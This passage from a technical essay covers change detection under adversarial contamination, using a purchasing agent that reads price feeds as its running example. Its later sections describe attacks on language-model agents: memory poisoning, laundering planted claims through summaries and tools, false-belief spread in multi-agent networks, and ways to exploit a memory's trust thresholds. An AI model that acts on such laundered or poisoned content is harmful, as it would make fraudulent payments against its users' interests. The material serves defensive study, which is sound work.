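Dandapanthula and Ramdas showed that a longer run length can't fully solve this. If nothing has changed and the staff look at the agent's report at the first alarm, every change in that report is false, however long the alarm took. The worst-case share of false discoveries is therefore 100 percent for any set of detectors with a finite run length. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time instead, so that a false report after a long wait counts for less than an early one.

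The simplest correction for monitoring K streams multiplies the e-detector's threshold by K. For 2,000 prices, this adds log(2,000) ≈ 7.6 to the threshold on the log scale, which delays detection of a rise to 110 by about 15 quotes when the bets use the likelihood ratio. A second rule allows r streams to be reported at once if each reaches 1/r of the corrected threshold, so a change in one stream is easier to report when many others also change.

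Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the rules on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations, with shifts of half a standard deviation. The delays are the average number of observations until a rule had identified 80 percent of the streams that changed.

| Rule | Threshold | Any false alarm when nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
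| Fixed correction | 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Sliding correction | 800,000 / r | 3% | 85 | 77 |

On honest data, the sliding rule is clearly better than the fixed correction. But planted alarms lower its threshold just as real ones do. If an attacker triggers nine false alarms, a tenth belief needs only a tenth of the usual evidence. The fixed correction is therefore safer for any belief that could cost the company a lot of money.

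The loss rule needs no correction for the number of beliefs if each belief's hazard rate is right, because the expected losses add up. But it depends heavily on that rate. One Bayesian rule in the same experiments assumed that each stream had an even chance of changing, and it reported a false change in 95 percent of runs where no stream changed.

### What a single planted quote can do

All the run lengths so far assume that every observation before the change is honest. The proof for CUSUM needs the likelihood ratio to behave like a fair bet, and this assumption fails when an attacker chooses the quote. A planted quote of 175 is 7.5 standard deviations above the old mean, so it scores 7.0 and sets off the alarm at 6.9 by itself, as would any quote above about 174. With honest quotes, a false alarm at that threshold would take at least 1,000 quotes on average. A planted quote of 200 scores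 9.5, which also passes the upper threshold of 9.2.

Raising the threshold is a poor defence. Each extra unit delays the detection of a real rise to 110 by two quotes, but an attacker can offset it by adding just 10 to the false price. To withstand a single quote of 300, the threshold would have to be above 19.5, and the rise to 110 would then take about 40 quotes to detect.

The attacker can also use the reset to hide a real rise. A planted quote of 35 scores −7.0, which resets to zero any total that hasn't yet reached 6.9, so the detector has to start collecting evidence again.

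E-detectors have the same gap. Shin and colleagues' guarantee on false alarms holds even if an adversary chooses when the change happens and what data follow it, but the observations before the change must still come from the honest process. With the bet x/100, a quote of 200 doubles the gambler's money, while a quote of 100,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

Shin and colleagues mention a variant that allows a share ε of the data to be corrupted, which belongs with the robust methods. A simpler safeguard is a bet that doesn't depend on how extreme a quote is. For data that are symmetric around the old average, Dandapanthula and Ramdas multiply the money by 1.5 after an observation above that average and by 0.5 after one below it. Starting from zero, it then takes 15 high quotes in a row to reach 1,000, and a planted quote of 100,000 has no more effect than a genuine one of 101.

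## Making the detector resist planted observations

A bet that depends only on whether a quote is above or below the old average gives extreme quotes no extra weight, but it also ignores most of the information in ordinary ones. Robust statistics has methods that limit the effect of extreme values while leaving ordinary values almost unchanged.

### Medians, trimmed means and caps

The simplest step is to switch to a median or a trimmed mean when summarising each morning's ten quotes. The median is the midpoint between the fifth- and sixth-highest quotes. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of quotes at each end, here the two highest and the two lowest, and averages the rest. The table shows roughly what each summary gives on average when the true market price is 100.

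| Summary | Standard deviation with honest feeds | One feed at 200 | Two feeds at 200 | Four feeds around 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2 | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.4 | 102 | 104 | 109 |
| Median | 3.7 | 101 | 103 | 108 |

Both robust summaries remove most of the effect of an isolated injection and add only a little random variation. They hardly help against the seller's four coherent feeds, because those quotes lie above nearly all the honest ones and move the middle of the ten near the top of the honest range. The trimmed mean can also fail badly when an attacker controls more feeds than it drops from each end. If the seller's four feeds showed 200, two would remain after trimming and the result would be about 137, while the median would stay just under 110.

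The designer of a CUSUM detector can cap the score of each quote. Without a cap, the score was x − 0.5, with x in standard deviations above the old mean, and one planted quote of 175 was enough to pass the threshold of 6.9. With a cap of +1, any quote of 115 or higher scores 1. Six planted quotes then add at most 6, so the attacker needs seven.

The cap also slows the detection of real changes. After a real rise to 110, the uncapped scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The cap cuts off whatever lies above 1, which lowers the mean by

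φ(0.5) − 0.5 · Φ(−0.5) = 0.352 − 0.154 = 0.198,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The mean score falls to 0.302, and the delay grows from 6.9/0.5 ≈ 14 quotes to 6.9/0.302 ≈ 23.

This comparison overstates how much the cap slows detection, because the cap also makes false alarms rarer. At the same threshold, the guaranteed average run length rises from 1,000 quotes to about 20,000. A designer who needs only 1,000 can lower the threshold to 4.8. The detector then takes about 16 quotes to notice a real rise. The extra delay of two quotes is worth accepting, because an attacker needs five planted quotes to set off the detector.

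A planted low quote can still cancel the evidence for a real rise, so the scores need a floor as well. With a floor of −1, a quote of 35 takes 1 off the total instead of 7. At a threshold of 6.9, the floor also shortens the delay from 23 quotes to 21, because genuine low quotes subtract less.

Caps work less well against a feed that shows a high price every day. If one quote in ten is planted and always scores 1, the guaranteed run length at a threshold of 6.9 drops from 20,000 quotes to about 340. Raising the threshold to 8.2 brings it back to 1,000 but increases the delay to about 27 quotes.

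### Comparing robust means before and after

Li and Yu built ARC ("adversarially robust change point detection"), a method that searches a finished record for changes. At each point, it calculates a robust mean of the observations in a window before the point and another for an equally long window after it. It then finds the points where the two means differ more than they do at any nearby point, and reports a change at each of these points where the difference exceeds a threshold.

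To get a robust mean, ARC splits the window's observations into two halves. It uses the first half to find the shortest interval that contains all but roughly the contaminated share of the points, then averages the points from the second half that fall inside that interval. This excludes planted quotes that are far from the rest. Using separate data for the interval and the average also makes the method easier to analyse.

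Li and Yu recommend windows of 10 to 30 times log(n) observations. For a year of 3,650 oil quotes, that is 8 to 25 mornings on each side of a possible change. In their simulations, the threshold was 0.6 or 8ε standard deviations, whichever was larger. A change in the oil price would have to exceed 8 to be detected with one captured feed in ten, and 16 with two. With two captured feeds, the detector would therefore miss a rise to 110, even though that much contamination can perfectly hide a rise of no more than 6.4.

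ARC needs ε for both the interval and the threshold, which Li and Yu call "probably unsatisfactory". They also tested a variant, aARC, which chooses ε automatically by assuming the honest data are normally distributed. In simulations, it did about as well as ARC with the correct ε. But on daily air-pollution readings from London, ARC with ε set to 0.01 often reported a change that aARC did not, because aARC behaved as if ε were large.

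Li and Yu also tested aARC on the Beijing readings, nearly four years of daily fine-particle averages on which an earlier robust method found only the planted change. They set 100 randomly chosen days from the first 1,000 to one high value and 50 of the remaining days to one low value, altering about a tenth of the record. A second existing method also found only the planted change, but aARC found the same two change points with and without the planted values. Because aARC splits the data at random, its result varies from run to run, so Li and Yu ran it more than 1,000 times and reported the most common answer.

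This result comes from one data set and one attack, which scattered planted values over the whole record. In the simulations where competing methods found the right number of changes, they usually located those changes more accurately than ARC did.

Part of that loss comes from using half of each window only to find the interval. Bhatt, Fang and Li (2022), in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination*, argue that this split can even hide a change. Their method uses every observation but passes each one through a function that levels off, so that a value counts for less the further out it lies and never for more than a fixed maximum. For oil quotes with one captured feed in ten, their formula caps each quote at about 13 above the centre. The designer has to subtract a rough estimate of the price first, because the formula depends on the distance from zero and would otherwise allow far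 more. Bhatt and colleagues report that their method was faster than ARC and detected changes better. However, they exclude attackers who study the data in order to hide a change, as an oil seller might do just before a price falls.

### How long a robust detector takes

A purchasing agent has to detect changes while data is still arriving. Tang and colleagues worked out how quickly any detector can do this if it must also limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm. The answer differs across four ranges of change size.

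| Size of the real change | Delay | What contamination costs |
|---|---|---|
| Too small, or too early in the record | The detector may never notice it | It sets the smallest change that a detector can find |
| Up to about one standard deviation | Four times as long for half the change | At most a constant factor |
| Larger, but within reach of extreme honest values | Shrinks more slowly if extreme honest values are common | At most a constant factor |
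| Larger still | The same for any size | It sets the minimum delay |

In the second range, the detector mainly needs enough data to average out ordinary noise, as it would without an attacker. In the third, it has to rule out a few extreme honest values as the cause of the jump. If honest data have the moderately heavy tails of a Laplace distribution, doubling the change halves the delay. With much heavier tails, the delay falls only with the logarithm of the change. In every range, the delay also grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because a detector that must almost never raise a false alarm has to become stricter over time.

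An attacker can slow a detector most in the fourth range. Suppose one quote in ten is planted. Three planted quotes in a row then occur about once in a thousand, so a detector that tolerates false alarms at that rate needs about three quotes at the new level before it can respond, whether those quotes show 200 or 2,000. By Tang and colleagues' lower bound, raising ε from 1 to 10 percent roughly doubles this minimum delay, and raising it to 40 percent makes it about 11 times as long.

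Their own detector compares the earliest observations on record with an equal number of the latest ones, trying every window length up to half the record. It compares medians for short windows and the same robust means as ARC for long ones. Its delays match the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors, but only for ε below 0.09, so the guarantee doesn't hold if one feed in ten is captured.

The constants are also large. Suppose one feed in twenty is captured, the agent has 1,000 quotes on record, and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the published settings, the detector can't compare medians until each window has 36 quotes, however big the jump. The medians can't detect a rise of one standard deviation, and the robust means need at least 455 quotes to detect it. At twenty quotes a day, that takes 23 mornings. The purchasing agent would therefore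 do better with a capped CUSUM if it knows the old price.

In simulations, Tang and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds because the theoretical ones were too cautious. They ran the detector 2,000 times for each size of change, each time on 2,400 observations with a change after the 600th and ε = 0.1. All four ranges appeared. As the change grew, the delay fell steeply, then more slowly, and levelled off when the change was well above one standard deviation. The simulations confirm the theory, but they don't test the detector against someone trying to fool it, because the contamination was random noise with a large spread, centred on the old mean.

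### Limiting one observation's effect on a Bayesian detector

The Bayesian detector has the same weakness as CUSUM. It multiplies its odds by the ratio of two probabilities, which has no upper limit, so when two captured feeds pushed the average to 120, that one morning's reading outweighed any reasonable prior.

Knoblauch and colleagues put a limit on it using the β-divergence, a measure of the mismatch between a model and data that gives little weight to observations the model considers very improbable. A standard detector scores an observation x by log f(x), where f(x) is its predicted probability density. The robust version scores it by

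f(x)^β / β − (1/(1 + β)) ∫ f(z)^(1+β) dz.

The logarithm falls without limit as x becomes less probable, whereas the first term of the new score can't fall below zero and the second doesn't depend on x. As β approaches zero, the differences between scores approach those of the standard detector. A larger β makes the new detector treat more observations as outliers.

We apply this to the oil price with β = 0.15, measuring prices in standard deviations of a morning's average. The table shows the factor by which one morning multiplies the odds of a change.

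| Morning's average | Standard detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 28 | 7 |
| 120 | 24 million | 34 |
| 200 | about 10¹⁹⁷ | 1.1 |

The factor rises to 34 at an average near 120 and then falls. With a hazard rate of 1/200, no single morning can raise the probability of a change above 15 percent. The robust detector also responds more slowly to real changes. After one, two and three mornings at 110, it gives a probability of change of 3, 37 and 92 percent, compared with 12, 94 and over 99.9 percent for the standard detector. It therefore needs three mornings rather than two for the probability to pass 50 percent.

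Knoblauch and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression models. With suitable settings, a single outlier can never make a change more likely than no change. They also apply the idea, with a separate β, to the estimate of the current level, so that an outlier doesn't distort the price estimate either. They explain that assuming extreme values are common isn't enough, because this makes an outlier more probable under both the old regime and a new one, so the ratio of the two probabilities changes little.

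They tested the detector on two data sets, neither of which involved an attacker. The first was 4,049 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, a standard data set that includes obvious outliers. The standard detector's most likely run length dropped to zero 145 times, and more than 90 percent of the changes this signaled were false. A more careful way of reading its output still flagged eight outliers as changes. The robust version flagged none, and its squared prediction error was 10 percent lower. The second data set was nitrogen oxide levels from 29 monitoring stations in London. The robust version found one change there, at the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003, while more than 90 percent of the changes that the standard detector found were false.

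The β-divergence method is slow because it has to approximate a new distribution for each possible run length at every step. Altamirano and colleagues add that small changes in β can alter the result a lot. Their own detector, which found no change in the Twitter flash crash, uses diffusion score matching. Diffusion score matching fits a model by comparing the slope of its log-density with the slope for the data, and it lets the designer weight each region of values separately. Low weights for extreme values limit the effect of one outlier. For many common models the updates need only simple algebra, and the detector ran more than ten times as fast as the β-divergence version.

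### A direct test against planted changes

The methods so far come from general work on outliers and contamination. Korycki and Krawczyk made an early attempt specifically at telling a planted change from a real one, in a study they circulated in 2020 and published in a journal in 2023.

In their taxonomy, isolated injections hinder adaptation to a real change but don't cause a false alarm. They suit an attacker who is still learning what the data look like. Coherent injections, which imitate a whole new pattern or "concept", can both hinder adaptation and cause a false alarm, but the attacker must know the real data well enough to make the planted examples fit together.

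Their detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. It reads the stream in batches of 25 to 100 examples. While the data stay the same, the reconstruction errors follow a predictable trend. The detector signals a change when the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next. Two additions protect it from planted data. One limits the influence of extreme examples during training, and the other models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

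Korycki and Krawczyk measured robustness by comparing a classifier's accuracy M₀ on a clean stream with its accuracy M under attack:

relative loss of robustness = (M₀ − M) / M₀.

By this formula a lower figure is better, but they treat higher figures as better in their tables. The tables probably show the share of accuracy that the classifier kept, so the ranking of the results is more reliable than the exact amounts.

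The experiments compared the detector with five existing ones on six artificial and six real data streams, each with between 1 and 9.6 million examples. The isolated attacks gave 5 to 25 percent of the examples a wrong label at random. The coherent attacks inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. Averaged over the 12 streams, the new detector scored 0.82 against isolated attacks, compared with 0.66 for the best-ranked existing detector. Against coherent attacks, the scores were 0.75 and 0.46.

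They also switched off the two protections separately. These averages include streams where only 5 to 30 percent of examples had labels, so they are a little lower.

| Version of the detector | Isolated attacks | Coherent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Truncation only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Truncation helped more against isolated attacks, and the noise model helped more against coherent ones. That makes sense because the planted examples in a coherent attack needn't be extreme individually, and the detector has to recognise them as a group.

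With 100 planted concepts, which made up only 2.5 percent of a stream of a million examples, the existing detectors left the classifier doing worse than random guessing. This was probably because each false alarm made the classifier discard what it had learned and start again from the planted examples. But the planted bursts were very short compared with the real regimes, so a detector that simply waited for 1,000 examples before accepting any change would probably have ignored them all with little harm to its performance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the new detector can recognise a planted concept that lasts.

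Later work addresses parts of the problem. Bhatt and colleagues and Tang and colleagues added guarantees for contaminated data, but these concern changes in an average. Zhao and colleagues extended the question to language-model agents in the memory tests described at the start, but they used fixed attacks. So neither the guarantees nor the tests answer the question about lasting planted concepts.

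### Why coherent injection still gets through

Robust methods rely on what most of the data agree on and discount the rest, including the first observations from a new regime. Suppose four suppliers raise their prices to around 125 and the other six haven't followed yet. The agent receives the same ten quotes, with a median of 108, as when the seller plants four of them. A method that ignored the seller's four feeds would also ignore the first four honest suppliers to raise their prices.

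The same happens over time. If the agent uses the median of the last 20 mornings, quotes reflecting a sudden real rise stay in the minority for the first ten mornings. If a planted rise lasts longer than that, the planted quotes become the majority and the agent treats honest quotes as outliers. After the attack stops, the median stays at the false price for about ten more mornings.

Capping the scores slows the seller down but doesn't stop it. Its four feeds can add 4 to the CUSUM total each morning, while the six honest feeds subtract about 3.2. The total passes 6.9 within about a week, climbing about as fast as it would after a real rise to 107. The β-divergence detector withstands one morning at 120, but after two in a row it assigns a 97 percent probability to a change.

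ARC's guarantee assumes that each observation, wherever it falls in the record, has at most an ε chance of being contaminated. Li and Yu point out that if an attacker can instead place all the planted observations next to a real change, the estimated date of that change can be wrong by as many observations as the attacker controls. If the attacker controls a tenth of a year's 3,650 quotes, the error could be 365 quotes, or more than 36 mornings.

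### Waiting out a burst

If an attacker can't sustain an attack for long, the agent can tell it from a lasting change by waiting. Korycki and Krawczyk rely on this, assuming that real changes become increasingly present in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of it.

With the capped CUSUM, the agent can keep the total running after the alarm. If seven planted quotes caused the alarm and the quotes are genuine again, the total falls by about 0.5 per quote and returns to near zero in little more than a morning. After a real rise to 110, it climbs by about 3 a morning and reaches about 16 after three mornings. The agent can therefore wait some mornings and adopt the new price only if the total is still above the threshold. The wait should be longer than any burst the attacker could sustain. If feed operators usually notice a hijacked feed within three days, five mornings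 is enough for most cases. When the rise is real, the agent keeps using the old price for those five mornings.

Waiting still does not stop a seller that owns its feeds, and it also filters out brief real changes. If a shortage raises the price to 110 for one week, an agent that waits five mornings adopts the new price just before it ends.

In the bank account case, there is no further message to wait for, because neither a supplier who sent a genuine notice nor a fraudster who sent a false one needs to write again.

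## Weighing sources and counting independent ones

When an agent can't tell from the observations alone whether a change is real, it can consider who supplied them. It can accept a change only if several sources report it, or give more weight to the sources it trusts more.

### Requiring several feeds to raise the alarm

So far the CUSUM detector has added the scores of all ten feeds into one total. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, showed that with this method, an attacker who controls a single feed can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the average run length instead of its logarithm.

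In a steady oil market, nine honest feeds subtract 4.5 from the total each morning, while a captured feed that always shows 175 adds 7. The total therefore climbs by 2.5 a morning, and an average run length of 1,000 mornings would require a threshold of about 2,500. If the price then rose to 110 and the attacker switched to showing 100, the total would take 625 mornings to reach that threshold. Capping the scores would only slow the climb.

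Bayraktar and Lai instead run a separate CUSUM for each feed and act on the second alarm. If the attacker controls at most one feed, at least one of the two alarms comes from a feed it doesn't control. The same reasoning covers M captured feeds if the agent waits for M + 1 alarms, but M must be less than half the total. Otherwise, the attacker could keep its feeds silent, and the remaining feeds could never raise enough alarms.

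With ten feeds and at most three captured, the agent waits for four alarms. If the seller sets off all three of its feeds, the fourth alarm still has to come from an honest feed. If the seller keeps them silent during a real rise, any four of the seven honest feeds are enough. Three captured feeds were too many when the agent pooled its quotes, so keeping the feeds separate helps.

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, compared this rule with two others. They assumed an attacker who knows when the real change happens and sees every honest observation. A voting rule acts when enough of the feeds' totals are above the threshold at once. A "low-sum" rule adds up only the smallest totals, here the lowest seven of the ten, and acts when their sum passes a threshold. If the seller pushes its three totals to the top, they drop out of the sum.

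Let γ be the average run length under the worst attack, I the average score of an honest quote after the change, and B the number of honest feeds that show the change. For very long run lengths, the worst-case delays are approximately

fourth alarm: log(γ) / I

low-sum rule: log(γ) / ((B − M) · I).

For the rise to 110, I is 0.5. With γ = 1,000 mornings and all seven honest feeds showing the rise, the formulas give the last two rows below. The first two rows show what a detector could achieve if the honest feeds were known.

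| Situation | Approximate delay in mornings |
|---|---|
| All ten feeds are honest, and the agent adds them up | 1.4 |
| Three are captured, and the agent knows which | 2.0 |
| Three are captured, the agent doesn't know which, low-sum rule | 3.5 |
| Three are captured, the agent doesn't know which, fourth alarm | 13.8 |

Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, proved a conjecture by Fellouris and colleagues that no rule could beat the low-sum delay in the limit. In the attack they used for the proof, the captured feeds send prices typical of a risen market before the rise, and prices typical of the old market after it. Each captured feed cancels an honest one, so three captured feeds out of ten leave the agent with the equivalent of four honest feeds.

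The advantage of the low-sum rule is smaller at realistic run lengths, because a sum of seven totals needs a higher threshold than the formula suggests. With thresholds that Fellouris and colleagues' bounds guarantee for 1,000 mornings, a rough calculation gives a delay of about 13 mornings for the low-sum rule and 18 for the fourth alarm. The low-sum rule is also slower when a rise spreads gradually. If only four of the seven honest suppliers have raised their prices, B − M is 1 and the two formulas give the same delay. If only three have, neither rule can respond properly, because three honest feeds look the same as three captured ones.

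The guarantee depends entirely on the cap M. The oil seller in the running example has four feeds, so it could produce all four alarms itself. A designer who allows for four captured feeds has to wait for five alarms or use the low-sum rule with the lowest six totals. The low-sum formula then gives a delay of about 7 mornings instead of 3.5. With five captured feeds, no rule of this kind works.

### When one mistake produces four alarms

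These results also assume that the honest feeds vary independently. Suppose four of the ten feeds take their prices from the same wholesale website. An attacker who changes that website, or an innocent typing error on it, produces four alarms without anyone touching the feeds. That is more than the three captured feeds the designer allowed for, although only one source changed. Those four feeds should count as one, which leaves seven independent sources.

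*Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying broadly enough to cover this. Two sources are in a copying relationship if they derive the same part of their data, directly or through other sources, from a common source, which may be one of the two.

Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. Two independent feeds will often agree on a correct price, but they will seldom both misplace the same decimal point, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives the amount by which one shared value multiplies the odds that the first source copies from the second:

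1 − s + s · P(second source gives this value) / P(both give it independently),

where s is the share of items that a copier copies. When the two sources disagree on an item, the multiplier is 1 − s.

Suppose a copier copies 80 percent of its items, each source is right 90 percent of the time, and each item has 50 equally likely wrong values. A shared correct value multiplies the odds that one source is copying the other by only 1.09. A shared mistake multiplies those odds by 400 and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2, so one shared mistake outweighs three disagreements.

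### Detecting copying while prices change

When facts change, an outdated value was once correct, and a feed that always repeats yesterday's price may be copying or may simply be slow. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, use the sources' update histories to tell these apart. Following another source's updates is not enough to make a source a copier. It becomes a suspect if it also

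- makes many of the same updates at about the same time, although neither source covers much of the data;
- makes the same mistakes; or
- repeats the other source's values after the real ones have already changed.

The method is a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state at each time step from observed data. Each pair of sources is in one of three states: the two are independent, one is currently copying from the other, or one is a copier but is currently updating on its own. The last state matters because a source that has copied before is more likely to copy again.

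Copying, the quality of each source and the true history of each fact all depend on one another, so the method estimates them in rounds. In each round, it measures how many real changes a source captures, how often its updates are wrong and how quickly it reacts. It uses these figures to estimate which sources copy, then revises the history of the facts, and stops when that history no longer changes. Dong and colleagues had no proof that the method always converges, but in their experiments it usually converged quickly.

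They illustrated the method with made-up data on where five researchers worked. In that data, one source copied from another only in 2003 and 2007. The model estimated the probability of active copying at nearly 100 percent in both years and at 2 percent in 2005. They also collected restaurant listings from 12 websites every week for about three months. One site, FoodBuzz, appeared to have copied from several others, including listings for restaurants that had closed.

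The agent can then discount an update by the probability that the source made it independently, which is the product of

1 − P(it copied this update from source j)

over all the other sources j. If a feed copied an update from one source with probability 0.5 and from another with probability 0.8, the update is independent with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same idea can be applied to the alarm rule. One original alarm and three that are each 10 percent likely to be independent add up to 1.3 alarms, far short of four.

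However, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that detecting copying through shared mistakes doesn't work when sources copy from a good source. If the wholesale website has been accurate for years, the four feeds that copy it share few mistakes and can look independent until someone tampers with the website. The method also isn't designed for deception, so the oil seller can add a little random variation to each of its feeds to keep them from ever sharing an exact value. The designer therefore also needs to find out who owns each feed and where it gets its prices.

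The same problem arises when the sources are other AI agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated networks in which some agents promoted made-up claims. Honest agents that accepted a claim published articles supporting it, and other agents found those articles when they searched for evidence. Up to 96 percent of the honest agents accepted the claims, and acceptance barely fell after the promoters left. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so the articles weren't the only cause. A purchasing agent that asked ten such agents about a supplier could get ten matching answers that all came from one planted claim.

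### A memory that weighs claims by trust

Alarm rules treat all sources alike, which is reasonable for ten similar price feeds. But the claims in an agent's written memory come from sources as different as the company's own records and a stranger's email. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studied a memory called Nous that weighs each claim by its reliability.

For each fact, Nous stores a probability for every candidate value, such as 95 percent for a supplier's old account and 5 percent for a new one. Let |V| be the number of candidates. When a claim with reliability r arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the claimed value by r and the probability of every other candidate by

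(1 − r) / (|V| − 1).

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. When r was the same for every claim, this did not help on 385 questions about ordinary conversations. A memory that kept only the newest value did about as well, probably because people in those conversations rarely contradicted themselves.

The method helped once reliability varied. Singh had a language model estimate r from the wording of each claim. Confident statements got 0.95 on average, and hedged ones ("I think", "maybe") got 0.23. Singh tested Nous on 60 short scenarios with contradictory or outdated statements. In the four types where confident statements tended to be true, Nous gave the right answer every time. Keeping the newest value was right 67 percent of the time, and a language model that reread all the statements was right 90 percent. In a fifth type, where the true statement was hedged and the false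 one confident, Nous was always wrong.

An attacker can choose to sound confident. False claims that Singh wrote in an authoritative style got a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore also gave each channel a trust level, based on its provenance, and set

r = min(provenance, content).

Confident wording can no longer raise a claim above the trust level of its channel, although hedged wording can still lower it.

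Singh tested this rule in a simulation with 400 trials for each setting. Four trusted claims first established a belief, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false claims through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the belief.

| How the memory decides | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
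| Most frequent value wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum of provenance and wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false claims the same trust as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time. The protection therefore comes from the trust levels, which Singh supplied by hand. Singh calls this an oracle, because the system did not have to work out the right levels itself. The data were also synthetic. A small coding assistant showed the same effects, but it worked on only one code repository and was not a deployed system.

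The rule can also reduce accuracy, because true corrections can arrive through channels with little trust. When Singh sent them through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. Accuracy was 21 percent in the noisiest scenarios and 88 percent in those with only occasional conflicts.

### The trust level at which a claim has no effect

Singh reports that the defence holds against any number of false claims if the channel's trust level is at most 0.5, and fails above about 0.55. The update rule explains this limit and shows when it is too high.

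A claim multiplies the odds of the claimed value, against any other candidate, by

r · (|V| − 1) / (1 − r).

The claim has no effect if this factor is 1, which means r · (|V| − 1) = 1 − r, and so

r = 1 / |V|.

Above this neutral point, every repetition makes the claimed value more likely, so an attacker who can repeat a claim without limit will eventually get the agent to believe it. The neutral point is 0.5 with two candidates, which matches Singh's limit, and 0.25 with four.

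Suppose an agent starts with four equally likely accounts and receives four claims supporting the true one, each with a reliability of 0.9. Each claim multiplies the odds of the true account against any other by 27, so it ends up ahead by about 531,000 to 1. A claim supporting a false account, from a channel with a trust level of 0.5, multiplies that account's odds against the true one by 3. Thirteen such claims put the false account ahead, even though the channel is within Singh's limit.

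The attacker may also be able to lower the neutral point. Nous adds any value it hasn't seen before to its list of candidates. If a fraudster mentions enough invented account numbers to bring the list to 11, the neutral point falls to 0.09. A claim with a trust level of 0.2, which lowered the odds of the account it named when there were two candidates, now multiplies the odds of the false account by 2.5.

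The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong values, so a claim becomes more persuasive as the number of candidates grows. Under that assumption, two unreliable sources would rarely name the same wrong account, so their agreement would be evidence that the account is right. A fraudster breaks the assumption by naming the same wrong account every time.

Trust levels below the neutral point create the opposite problem. A claim makes the claimed value less likely, so an attacker can discredit the true value by asserting it. Suppose there are two candidate values, and four trusted claims with a reliability of 0.9 have put the true one ahead by 6,561 to 1. Each assertion of the true value through a channel with a trust level of 0.2 divides its odds by four, so after seven assertions the false value is ahead. Singh's flood test wouldn't reveal this weakness, because its attacker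 always asserted the false value.

The weakness also affects honest sources. When there are two candidate values, a cautious but true statement with a reliability of 0.23 lowers the odds of the value it supports by 70 percent. A true correction with a trust level of 0.3 lowers the odds of its value by 57 percent. This effect may explain part of the drop in accuracy to 54 percent.

The remedy is a floor at the neutral point:

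r = max(1/|V|, min(provenance, content)).

A distrusted claim then has no effect, so nobody can use it to discredit the truth. The floor doesn't stop a flood of claims through a channel whose trust level is above neutral, so the designer should set the trust level of channels open to strangers to exactly 1/|V| and update it whenever the list of candidates grows. The agent can still record claims from those channels as a reason to check, but the claims don't change its beliefs.

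### How planted text loses its label

Trust levels are useful only if they stay attached to the information. *Laundering* means removing information's untrusted origin by passing it through something the agent trusts. Singh sent the same false claims through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The attack succeeded every time when the claims took on the tool's trust level, and never when they kept the level of their original source. However, Singh's system could not follow claims through tools by itself, and Singh describes doing so as the hard part of the defence.

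Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder content. For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent reads the fraudster's letter and writes "the supplier has moved to a new account" in its notes. A week later, the sentence looks like the agent's own knowledge.
- **A trusted tool.** The company's document system extracts the account number from the letter and returns it as a normal search result.
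- **False corroboration.** The fraudster sends the number by letter, by email and on a web page, and the agent counts three sources.

A filter that reads the stored text can't reliably catch these, because the summary and the search result contain nothing suspicious. A record of where each item came from also fails if the agent loses the link when it rewrites a text, or if the record traces the item back only as far as the trusted tool.

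### Authority bound to origin

In Louck's solution, a separate monitor labels each item when the agent first stores it, and the label determines what the item may be used for. The monitor bases the label on the channel the item came through, never on its wording. Content from outside can't justify a payment or another consequential action. The agent's own notes may inform such an action, while input from the user or a trusted tool may justify it.

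Anything the agent derives from several items gets the label of the least trusted one. The summary of the fraudster's letter therefore stays untrusted, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received the letter as input. The monitor labels a tool's output using only the labels of its inputs, so it doesn't require access to the tool's internals.

An untrusted account number becomes usable if at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and the bank, confirm it, or if the user approves the specific payment. Copies of the letter don't count as confirmation, however many there are. The user's approval covers one payee and one amount, and works only once.

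Louck compared this design with other types of defence on eight language models. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Basis of the defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Score for the content | 0% | 68% |
| Links to earlier items | 0% | 47% |
| Permissions within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Origin | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences blocked a legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The origin-based defence asked for approval when an action relied on unconfirmed outside information. In a separate test of its parts, removing the origin labels made attacks succeed as often as they did with no defence. Removing the confirmation option let no attacks through, but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96 to 77 percent.

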